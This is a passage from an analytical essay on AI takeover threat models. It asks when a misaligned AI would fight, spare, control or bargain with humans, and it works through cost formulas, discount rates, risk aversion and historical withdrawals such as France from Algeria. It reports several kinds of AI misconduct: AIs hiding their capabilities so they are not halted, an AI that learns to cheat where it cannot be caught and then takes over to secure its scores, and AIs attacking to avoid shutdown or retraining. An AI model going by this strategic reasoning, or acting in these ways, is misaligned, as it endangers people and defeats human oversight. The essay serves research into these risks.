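A weaker AI could nevertheless be more violent during a takeover. Greenblatt thinks less powerful AIs might kill a larger share of people because they would be less confident of winning otherwise, although sparing people could help them keep human allies. Christiano thinks humanity's most likely cause of death after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is wrong, an AI might take the land people live on even if it could do without that land, because a delay of a few days could let a rival get ahead.

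## The view that humans could cost more to subdue than they are worth

A misaligned AI might decide, as de Gaulle did about Algeria, that the fight was more trouble than it was worth. People are numerous, armed and spread over the planet. Most of what an AI could take from them, such as energy and metal, exists in far larger amounts in places where nobody would resist. The AI could stop fighting humans without coming to like them or changing its goals, because it noticed that the same effort gained it more elsewhere.

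Soares answers that a capable AI could take Earth and everything else as well. But Earth would still have to be worth the resources needed to take it, including those needed to fight a war if people fight back.

### Controlling, removing or ignoring people

Empires wanted living subjects who would work and pay taxes, and governing such people takes a lot of soldiers. France had 400,000 troops in Algeria, about one for every 22 Muslims. At that ratio, governing eight billion people would take more than 350 million soldiers or robots, over ten times the size of all the world's armed forces today.

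An AI could probably manage with fewer, since cameras and software can do much of the watching. But it might not want subjects at all. If its own machines could mine, build and make repairs, human labour would be worth little to it. An AI that wanted only the land, like the settlers in Yudkowsky's example of the Americas, could avoid ruling subjects, which is the most expensive part of running an empire.

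It would have roughly three options:

| Option | What the AI pays for | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Control people | Watching and policing billions of them | Every year |
| Remove people | Winning everywhere, including in remote places | Mostly once |
| Ignore people | Guarding its own sites and repairing sabotage | Every year, if people keep attacking |

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that removing people would be easier than controlling them, because to be safe the AI would have to catch every attempt to build a rival AI, however well hidden. A commenter replied that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

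How much of a burden guarding humans would be depends on how much energy the AI has. If guarding each person took as much energy as that person's body uses, guarding the whole population would take 800 gigawatts. That would be a negligible share of the supply for an AI that had captured the Sun's output, but more than a fifth of the world's electricity for one that relied on today's power stations.

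The choice also depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose that guarding people uses 2 units of resources a year for ever and removing them uses 30 units once. A perfectly patient AI would remove them, because guarding them would use more than 30 units after 15 years. But at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, guarding them for ever is equivalent to using 20 units today, so the AI would rather guard them. The two options are equivalent at a discount rate of just under 7 per cent.

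Ignoring people would take the fewest resources if they mostly left the AI's machines alone. They would be more likely to do that if the AI were not building on their land.

### How hard humans would be to remove

In 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied whether an AI could kill every human. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. After looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change, it concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible.

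Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had started to collapse. The last is much harder for any AI that still depends on people.

RAND's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI whose goal was land or safety would not need to kill everyone. It would lose interest in fighting humans only after killing most of them. The last few thousand people in remote places would be the hardest to find and would pose the least danger, so under the rule for when to stop, the AI should give up the search once finding more people takes more effort than it is worth.

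The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND that humans would probably never regain control once they had lost it to an AI, so the AI could take as long as it liked to wipe them out. This is a good objection to the idea that being hard to wipe out would protect humans indefinitely. But it assumes that the AI has already won control, which could take most of the effort.

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people. Leaving aside cases where industrial growth kills everyone, he guesses the takeover would kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

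### Whether humans could force a settlement

If an AI would lose a lot in a war with humans, humans might be able to get something in return for not fighting. People on AI forums have argued about how much. Optimists think a rational AI should prefer a deal even to a war it was sure to win, and that humans could insist on anything up to the amount the AI would lose in the war.

If humans are easy to defeat, they can't insist on keeping much, yet they would need a lot at first. Eight billion people would cover about 4 per cent of the world's land even at the population density of Bangladesh, and farming currently takes up around a third of the world's land.

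This problem would shrink as the AI's economy grew. Suppose people could live decently on a tenth of what the world produces today. If output doubled every year, that amount would be only about 0.01 per cent of the total after ten years. A deal would therefore take up the largest share of the AI's resources in the early years, when it had the least to spare. Humans could also do it the most damage in those years, so they might have to drive their hardest bargain then.

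Humans could try to make war less worthwhile for the AI by resisting, or by threatening to wreck things it wants, such as power stations and chip factories. Sceptics doubt either would be enough against an AI that had spread too widely for anyone to switch it off. People also depend on power stations, so the AI might not believe a threat to destroy them. And some governments might accept terms that others rejected.

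The Algerian rebels never had to threaten anything on that scale, because de Gaulle had come to see little value in Algeria. Humans would likewise find it much easier to make an AI give up if it had little to gain from Earth.

### What Earth would add

An AI that was already collecting the rest of the Sun's light would increase its energy supply by less than a billionth if it took Earth's share too.

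Christiano gives a broader estimate in a comment under Soares's post, guessing that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of this gain would come from saving time, since keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year.

Greenblatt came to a similar conclusion in 2025. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would probably reduce the resources that AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

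A month's delay would lose the AI very little because it could use those resources for so long. If it expected to use them for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time. Soares points out that the expansion of the universe is also carrying galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that started later would reach fewer of them. But that loss is also tiny over a single month.

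The resources needed to spare humans also depend on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt estimates that avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of all resources. Ruining the planet and keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and scanning their brains and keeping only digital copies might take about a trillionth. An AI that stopped fighting purely to save effort would have no reason to pick the option people would like best.

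These figures are informed guesses. Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative, and Christiano says the delay depends on how quickly AI develops. Christiano adds that on views like Soares's, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. If so, an AI would give up even less by sparing humans.

The estimates also depend on the AI being patient. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, an AI delayed by one month would lose about 0.8 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, which is eight million times Greenblatt's upper figure of a billionth. An impatient AI would therefore have a much stronger reason to build over people's land. But Greenblatt notes that it would also care less about a takeover whose benefits were years away, and would be more likely to accept a deal from humans.

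### Why space is not yet an alternative

An AI can treat Earth as negligible only if it has somewhere else to go. At the end of 2026, computing in space consists of a few small satellites and plans for much larger systems.

On 25 November 2026 the US communications regulator approved SpaceX's request to launch a million satellites to serve as data centres (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX has until November 2033 to deploy the first satellite and until 2040 to deploy them all. Six days after the approval, Nvidia presented a computing platform it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

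Other projects are at the prototype stage. Google aims to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects data centres in space to seem fairly normal in about a decade (Quartz, 2026). The start-up Starcloud plans to send a prototype to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). Starcloud has plenty of money, but Dina (2026) thinks it will have trouble booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 (*Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*).

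Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimated that data centres in space would become as cheap as those on the ground if launch costs fell from about $1,500 per kilogram to around $100. It concluded that orbit was unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could house much of the computing capacity that companies build during the 2030s.

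An AI with a million satellites would still depend on Earth. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, so Forethought assumes that a data centre there would lose about 9 per cent of its computing power each year. After five years it would have lost 38 per cent, and its owner would be due to replace the rest. The new chips, satellites and rockets would all come from Earth. Satellites are also easy to see and shoot down.

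If an AI retreated to orbit and left hostile humans in control of Earth's surface, its hardware would gradually wear out. Earth would be more like France, the home country that supplied the army, than like Algeria. The AI could safely abandon Earth only after it had built mines, chip factories and power plants somewhere else.

Forethought's forecast leaves out the possibility that AI transforms engineering, so a very capable AI might move computing into space sooner than the forecast suggests. It would have a strong reason to try, since Forethought estimates that computing in space could eventually grow to about a billion times the limit on Earth. But it would first need factories and launch sites on the ground, where people live.

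Suppose an AI controls 1 per cent of the world's industry and can double its share of output every year. Seizing the other 99 per cent would save it between six and seven years. That is less than a billionth of ten billion years, so a patient AI that was sure of reaching space eventually would gain almost nothing by seizing Earth. But the people who owned the other 99 per cent might refuse to sell it rockets or chips, so the main benefit of seizing Earth would be a better chance of ever leaving.

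### When the fight would pay

Whether an AI should fight depends on four quantities, which can all be measured as percentages of everything it hopes to achieve:

- G is what it would gain by taking Earth from humans.
- C is what the war would cost. If the AI lacks spare capacity, C includes whatever the same machines could have earned elsewhere.
- r is the risk of losing everything by fighting. (In the earlier formula for a state that leaves a war, r was the risk created by leaving.)
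- t is the risk of losing everything later because of humans it left alone.

Fighting pays if

G + t > C + r

This assumes that a victory would completely remove the danger from humans. It also leaves out small overlaps, such as the chance that the AI would lose its gains from Earth along with everything else.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the formula works.

| The AI's situation | G | t | C | r | G + t | C + r | Better choice |
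|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large industry in space, humans almost harmless | about 0 | 0.001 | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Leave humans alone |
| Large industry in space, humans might build a rival AI | about 0 | 0.1 | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Fight |
| Some industry in space | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Leave humans alone |
| Only on Earth, likely to win | 40 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 25 | Fight |
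| Only on Earth, likely to lose | 40 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 50 | 65 | Don't fight yet |

Earth is worth the same to both AIs with large industries in space, yet one leaves humans alone and the other attacks them. If G is a billionth, the gap between the two risks in the first row is 90,000 times what Earth is worth. At that scale, an AI deciding whether to fight would barely consider Earth's resources and would instead compare the danger of attacking with the danger of leaving people alone.

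Earth's small value therefore removes only one motive for attacking humans, and the AI could still attack to make itself safer. Christiano thinks the danger from humans would be easy to manage. He guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on defence and have far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. If he is right, t could be close to zero without a war, and even a very small risk from attacking would be a reason not to attack.

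By contrast, an AI that is confined to Earth and likely to win would attack even if humans posed no threat to it, because 40 is more than 25. If it is likely to lose, it holds back but has not lost interest in fighting, which would become the better choice if the AI grew strong enough to bring r below 45.

France's decision to leave Algeria did not depend much on the risks r or t, so de Gaulle could weigh the cost of the war against what Algeria was worth. An AI could do the same only if both risks were small or about equal, as they are for the AI with some industry in space. That AI could do without Earth, but a war would still use significant resources.

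A war with humans might not remain a heavy burden on an AI for long. If its industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and a war that would have taken 5 per cent of its resources at the start would then take about 0.005 per cent. Earth would also be worth far less to it by then, but if it ever came to see humans as a danger, it could attack them using almost none of its resources.

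## The view that an AI's goals could make the fight not worth having

An AI that could defeat humans using almost none of its resources might still leave them alone if it had little use for victory. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three conditions for an AI to rationally attempt a takeover: it must be able to plan, have suitable goals, and be in a situation that favours the attempt. The AI's likely losses in a war and its odds of winning are part of the situation. Several kinds of goal could keep an AI from fighting even when its situation favours it.

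### Goals that can be met

An AI with a satiable goal, such as keeping one greenhouse at 20 degrees, needs only a heater, some electricity and a few spare parts, so a second power station would not help it. An AI with an insatiable goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can always use more resources.

The chart shows how much utility the AI gets from resources if its goal is satiable (S) or insatiable (I). B marks the points where the two utilities are equal.

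```
Utility
 100 |     S-----S-----S-----S-----B
  80 |    /                  I
  60 |   /             I
  40 |  /        I
  20 | /   I
   0 B-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+
     0     20    40    60    80    100  Resources
```

Suppose each AI has 20 of 100 units of resources and could fight for the rest, with an even chance of ending up with all or none. Fighting would raise the paperclip maker's average utility from 20 to 50, so it should fight. The greenhouse AI already has a utility of 100 with its 20 units. Fighting would cut its average to 50, and even a certain victory would gain it nothing.

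But a satiable AI is peaceful only once it has enough. With 10 units, the greenhouse AI would be at 50 and would fight if its chance of winning were better than even. An AI that needed a whole galaxy to be satisfied would behave much like the paperclip maker while it was confined to Earth.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately meet AI goals that are easy to satisfy. For example, if training leaves an AI wanting high scores, developers can give it the top score after every task unless they catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares this to the way stable societies make sure people can get food honestly, since almost anyone would lie or steal to eat.

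In theory, an AI whose wants are all easy to satisfy would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above roughly 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep their promise. If it were 95 per cent confident, it would need about a 94 per cent chance of winning. But the developers would first have to find out what it wants. When Mallen tried this twice with Claude Opus 4.6, the model reluctantly chose a charity donation once and denied having any preference the other time.

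### The goal that never fills up

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would have only goals that can be fully satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, they point out that divers who run out of air will fight to reach the surface, but don't stockpile oxygen at home. The same people may also want to make the world better, which they could always do more of. A set of goals can't be fully satisfied if even one of them is open-ended.

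Even a simple goal can give an AI a reason to want more resources. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use more energy to check the paint again, or build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. It might want the resources of other stars in case distant aliens turned up millions of years later.

This shows what an AI would do if extra resources were free, but a fight carries a risk of losing what the AI already has. Take an AI whose satiable goals are fully met and worth 100. Winning everything would add v through its one insatiable goal, and losing would leave it with nothing. It should fight only if its chance of winning, p, is high enough:

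p > 100 ÷ (100 + v)

| Value of the insatiable goal (v) | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% |

An insatiable goal that is worth very little therefore gives an AI almost no reason to start a war it might lose. The formula leaves out any danger from humans later on, and such a danger would make the AI accept worse odds.

No such threshold applies to resources the AI can take without risk. Even with v at 0.01, it would build on any asteroid it could reach, and on people's farmland if they couldn't resist. So Soares and Yudkowsky's argument is strong only for an AI that couldn't lose.

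A commenter on Forethought's newsletter thinks diminishing returns would stop an AI from using up the world's resources to be very sure its task was done. Diminishing returns would stop it from risking much to check the paint a tenth time, but they wouldn't stop it from running that check if the electricity was free.

Mallen raises a related problem. If 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious, then once the easy part is satisfied, the ambitious part determines nearly everything the AI does. The easy part would still give the AI a reason to avoid getting caught, which would make it more cautious than an AI that was ambitious throughout.

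Soares and Yudkowsky call the argument about sums a simplification. Their deeper reason, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They expect training an AI to hold back would fix the problem only superficially. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to do its work.

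This forecast is about minds that nobody has built yet, and it rests on an interpretation of past research. An AI that already had what it wanted would also be taking a gamble if it built a hard-working servant, because the servant might have other goals.

### Goals limited to one place or task

A local goal depends only on what happens in one place or during one task. An AI that cared only about a single laboratory would gain nothing directly from ruling Asia, but it could still want the rest of the planet for spare parts and defences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will strip regions it doesn't care about if their resources help it elsewhere. For this AI, those regions would be everywhere outside the laboratory.

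Limiting an AI's goals in time protects people better than limiting them in space. If an AI cares only about its score on a task that ends in an hour, resources it seizes next year can't raise that score. It might still seize control of the scoring if it could do so within the hour.

Mallen describes how training could make this more likely. In this scenario, developers catch an AI cheating for a higher score and train it not to, but the training mostly teaches it to avoid cheating in ways they can detect. After enough rounds, they see no cheating. The AI eventually takes over to secure its scores, although the developers would have lost almost nothing by giving it those scores.

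### Impatience

A high discount rate would make an AI less interested in a takeover but more dangerous after one. Imagine that a takeover would take five years, succeed half the time and then yield 100 units a year. Humans offer yearly payments that start now and end if the AI rebels. If the AI trusts the offer and has a discount rate of d, payments of more than 50 ÷ (1 + d)⁵ units a year are worth more to it than a takeover.

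| Discount rate per year | Payment needed | Loss from a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 31 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 7 | 3.3% |

The most impatient AI would accept 7 units a year, but after a takeover it would lose 3.3 per cent of everything it hoped for with each month it delayed in order to spare humans.

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks a very slight wish to keep humans alive might not be enough if a month's delay would make the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it values. An AI with a discount rate of only 0.0012 per cent a year would lose a millionth in that month. A mildly impatient AI may be the worst kind for humans. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, it would want to be given almost as much as a perfectly patient AI, which would want 50, but it would lose 800 times Greenblatt's figure from a month's delay.

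### Aversion to risk

An AI is risk-averse in resources if each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before, so that it prefers a smaller, safer gain to a larger, riskier one. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011), Shulman argued that most goals would make an AI risk-averse. Such an AI would accept credible offers of cooperation unless it was very confident of winning a conflict.

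Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to be risk-averse in case attempts to give them the right goals fail. Their main example is an AI whose utility from a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI would prefer a certain $40, which has a utility of 0.33, to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.32. Its utility can never exceed 1, so it values the whole universe barely more than $1,000.

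If this AI had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, the attempt would be worth about 0.5 to it, or half the value of success. A promise of $394 would be worth more, even if the AI thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. A later payment would have to be larger, about $633 if it came in five years, at a discount rate of 10 per cent. An AI that valued every dollar equally would instead want more than half the universe.

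Larger payments would deter the AI further. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley calculates that with a salary worth $800 in total, the AI would attempt a takeover only if it was more than 99.97 per cent sure of winning. But if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid, no offer is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this would be true of extremely powerful AIs. They hope that weaker ones would first reveal their real goals in return for money, and help to make later AIs safe.

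A critic in the same discussion objected that a decisive takeover might be the safest course for a strong AI, since free humans could interfere with its plans at any time. Thornley and MacAskill answer such worries by arguing that a risk-averse AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and that even a small payment would let it do some good by its own standards. This answer again depends on the AI being more likely to be paid than to win. If that stops being true, leaving humans free becomes the riskier choice, and a risk-averse AI has a reason to fight.

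It is also unclear how well developers could train an AI to be risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if they had been given one of these descriptions. In one test question, the AI has $70,000 and must choose between two bets that could each lose all of it. One offers an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000, and the other a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. The risk-averse choice is the $28,000 bet.

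Google's two Gemma models became about as risk-averse as they were when given the description. Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less on average, although the best-trained versions did well on questions in an unfamiliar form. The larger Gemma model became too cautious about bets that were only slightly worth taking. All four models also became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, so training for risk aversion may make an AI more impatient.

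These bets were hypothetical, so they can't show what an AI would do with a real chance to seize power. Dhoot and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models learned risk aversion from small bets but only partly applied it to enormous ones.

### A dislike of rapid change

An AI might not want the very fast industrial growth that could kill people as a by-product. If its industry grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 234 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with ten years if it doubled every year. At the slower rate, humans would have much longer to adapt or negotiate.

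Greenblatt thinks this possibility makes only a small difference, because an AI that was in no hurry could still kill people through its other activities. An AI that disliked change might also want to stop humans from causing change, especially from building new AIs.

### A slight wish that humans live

Greenblatt gives two reasons why an AI that had taken over might want to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or others might reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it meets later or agents it will never meet. Bargaining with agents it can't contact is called acausal trade. Each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

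He guesses there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70. A slight motive could fail because the AI was impatient or in a race with other AIs. The AI might also neglect it, as people and organisations rarely handle tiny priorities well when these are unlike the rest of their work.

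Greenblatt then adjusts for a 30 per cent chance that the motive is much stronger, and for AIs that don't want fast growth. This leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Including deaths from the takeover itself, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. All these figures assume that misaligned AIs take over.

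A commenter under the Redwood Research post found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If Greenblatt is right about how likely a slight motive is to be enough, the chance that such a motive exists and is enough falls from 68 per cent to at most 12 per cent. They therefore disagree almost entirely about whether the motive would exist.

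The commenter gives only 1 per cent to concern that comes from training. The commenter thinks that if developers could make an AI care about people in a lasting way, it would probably not have taken over, and that if training only partly worked, the AI would probably be content with crude simulated humans who praised it all day. The commenter gives another 1 per cent to trade with humans in parallel histories where alignment succeeded, because those histories would be too rare for their humans to have much to offer. The commenter gives 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens, because the aliens would have to care about losing humans in particular, rather than accept a trillion other happy beings instead.

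The point about training is a good one, because a takeover would be evidence that the developers failed to give the AI the right goals. But the AI could still have some concern for people. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would care in the right way, and they give further examples in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

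It also matters whether the AI places a fixed value on human lives or reserves a share of its resources for them. The commenter imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion units, so it would give up at most 8 million stars to spare them. Our galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so if the delay needed to save humans lost the AI even one such galaxy, it would let them die. An AI that set aside a millionth of its resources for humans, however much it had, could easily accept the delay.

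### More than one AI

If one AI lost interest in fighting humans, other AIs might still fight. If ten powerful AIs each independently had a 90 per cent chance of losing interest, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent. Copies of one model would probably have much more similar goals, so either all of them or none of them might lose interest.

Competition could also mean that an AI has to give up far more to spare humans. If two equal AIs both double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Without a rival, the same pause would lose it less than a billionth of what it could eventually reach. The two could agree to pause together, but Greenblatt warns that AIs might fail to coordinate. He also thinks that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them is to benefit from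 mass deaths, for example from a pandemic.

An aggressive AI might try to recruit other AIs. Thornley and MacAskill think risk-averse AIs would be hard to bribe, because they care more about an offer's credibility than its size. Such an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay it $394 to a 50 per cent chance that a rival would keep a promise to give it the whole universe.

However, refusing to join an attack would not stop it. An AI that slightly preferred humans to survive might have to fight the attacking AI to protect them. Greenblatt's billionth of the AI's resources would be enough for a month's delay, but not for a war against an equally powerful AI.

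## Whether an AI could safely leave undefeated humans behind

The FLN, the Vietnamese communists and the Afghan rebels could not destroy the powers that left them undefeated, so those powers could misjudge what their enemies would do next and still survive. Mack's theory covers only wars of this kind. An AI's war with humans might be different, because people could switch the AI off or build a second AI to oppose it.

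Totschnig (2023) complains in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have neglected this motive. He says they have worried about an AI that does harm while pursuing a badly chosen objective, and overlooked one that deliberately tries to eliminate humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence. That is not quite fair to Soares, who asks in *But why would the AI kill us?*, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He argues that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might endanger the first even if people on their own could not.

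Undefeated humans could attack an AI that left them alone, or build a rival to it. This makes them more dangerous than jellyfish, to which optimists sometimes compare them. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, but jellyfish can only sting people who touch them.

An early AI would also run on computers that people own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the law treats an AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it and can expect the government's help if it resists. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would then have to face everyone else. Each side therefore has a reason to make any attack decisive. They illustrate the situation with invented payoffs:

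| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An AI that had lost interest in fighting would be in the bottom row. If humans attack, it gets 0 instead of the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 3,000 instead of the 5,000 it would get by attacking. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual war.

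The result depends on the assumptions that victory is worth much more than peace and that a human attack would be disastrous for the AI. Neither necessarily holds for an AI with most of its industry in space. If conquering Earth gained the AI almost nothing and a human attack did little damage, ignoring humans could be the better choice whatever they did.

### The bargaining model of war

Most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out a bargaining model based on this idea, and *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) applies it to AI.

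Suppose sides A and B are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d, and the winner takes the rest. A can expect p(1 − d) from war, so it will accept any share above that. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will agree to leave A anything below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer a deal to war if

p(1 − d) < A's share < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

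If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein mistakenly gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's minimum and would shrink the range in this example to a single point. Salib and Goldstein use the same numbers and get the right answer.

The range is d wide, so there is exactly as much to bargain over as the war would destroy. Even the likely winner therefore has a good reason to settle if the war would be ruinous, but there is almost no room for a deal if it would destroy only a thousandth of the resources.

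Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human power because a vastly stronger AI would have no need to negotiate. He compares such an AI to a person stepping on an anthill. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources, it would insist on at least 98 per cent of them in a settlement. Humans could hope for between 1 and 2 per cent.

### What could break a deal

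The two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the AI puts its chance of victory at 70 per cent while humans put it at 40 per cent. The AI will demand at least 0.56, and humans will offer at most 0.52. In general, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than

d ÷ (1 − d)

The less destructive a war would be, the smaller the misjudgment that can start it. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the two sides must together overestimate their chances of winning by more than 25 percentage points for misjudgment to start it. If it would destroy a twentieth, about 5 points is enough.

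Goldstein expects large misjudgments of who would win a war between humans and AI. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there has been no such war to learn from. Some people may also think of AIs as obedient tools and put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent, which would leave them no reason to negotiate.

The AI could make this worse by hiding its strength. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses a situation in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them will hide their ability, including well-meaning ones that want to keep running. Humans would then learn nothing from testing when they most needed to know how strong the AI was.

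A deal could also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning a war today and will have a 90 per cent chance in five years, and that war at either time would destroy a fifth of the resources. If humans fight now, they can expect 40 per cent of the resources on average. If they wait five years, they could expect only 8 to 28 per cent from a new deal. If most of what they care about lies beyond those five years, they would do better to attack now, and an AI that foresees this may attack first.

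An enforceable promise by the AI to keep to today's terms would solve the problem. But Salib and Goldstein explain that no court would be left to hear the case if an AI broke a contract not to destroy humanity. Mohseni thinks a device that binds the AI would work best if humans built it while the AI still needed them. Even then, the device would have to keep binding an AI that might later be smart enough to get around it.

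Humans would have trouble making promises too. An AI that left them alone would want an assurance that they would never build a rival AI, but no government can promise this on behalf of all the others, and a single secret project could break the agreement.

Some compromises would change who is stronger. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. Humans might be willing to leave an AI alone if they could turn it off, but accepting the switch would make the AI much weaker in any later dispute.

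### No shoreline to withdraw behind

France withdrew from Algeria across the Mediterranean, and the last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan over a bridge on the border river. Everyone could see that they had left and would have noticed if they had returned. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on conspicuous boundaries like these, such as coastlines or the distinctions between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and conventional weapons.

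Goldstein thinks a war with AI would have few such boundaries. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own for humans to spare in exchange for the AI sparing theirs. Its data centres may be in human cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing their own people.

He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without a border or a shared custom, neither side has much reason to think so.

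This also makes it hard for an AI to show that it has left. Humans might see the attacks stop while the same data centres kept running and the same factories kept growing. They could reasonably suspect that the AI was preparing another attack.

### When leaving is only a pause

Britain twice withdrew from a war against an undefeated enemy and later came back. In December 1880 the Boers, descendants of mostly Dutch settlers, rebelled in the Transvaal, a southern African republic that Britain had annexed three years earlier. They beat a small British force at Majuba Hill in February 1881. William Gladstone's government could have sent a larger army but restored the Transvaal's self-government that year.

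In 1886 prospectors found an enormous goldfield in the Transvaal, which made it far more valuable and paid for modern rifles and artillery. In October 1899, with British reinforcements on the way, the Boers attacked first, as the bargaining model predicts for a side that expects to be weaker later. Britain needed about 450,000 troops and more than two and a half years to win.

In Sudan, the followers of a religious leader called the Mahdi captured Khartoum in January 1885 and killed General Charles Gordon, who had gone there to evacuate it. Britain abandoned most of the country that year. The Mahdists invaded Egypt in 1889, but an Anglo-Egyptian force destroyed their army. In 1896 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener began to reconquer Sudan, building a railway across the desert to supply itself. At Omdurman in 1898 it killed more than 10,000 Mahdists and lost about 50 men.

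Britain returned to Sudan partly because it feared that France would reach the upper Nile first. The railway and better guns had also made the war much easier to win. A fast-growing AI that had given up a war because it required too many resources could likewise return to it if it had a new reason to fight.

Laws, public opinion and a freer press at home helped to keep the United States from returning to Vietnam and the Soviet Union from returning to Afghanistan. An AI would have no such obstacles, so its decision to stop fighting would be easier to reverse. Whether the AI still wanted anything from the war would matter more to humans than whether the war required too many resources.

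### Whether humans would fight back

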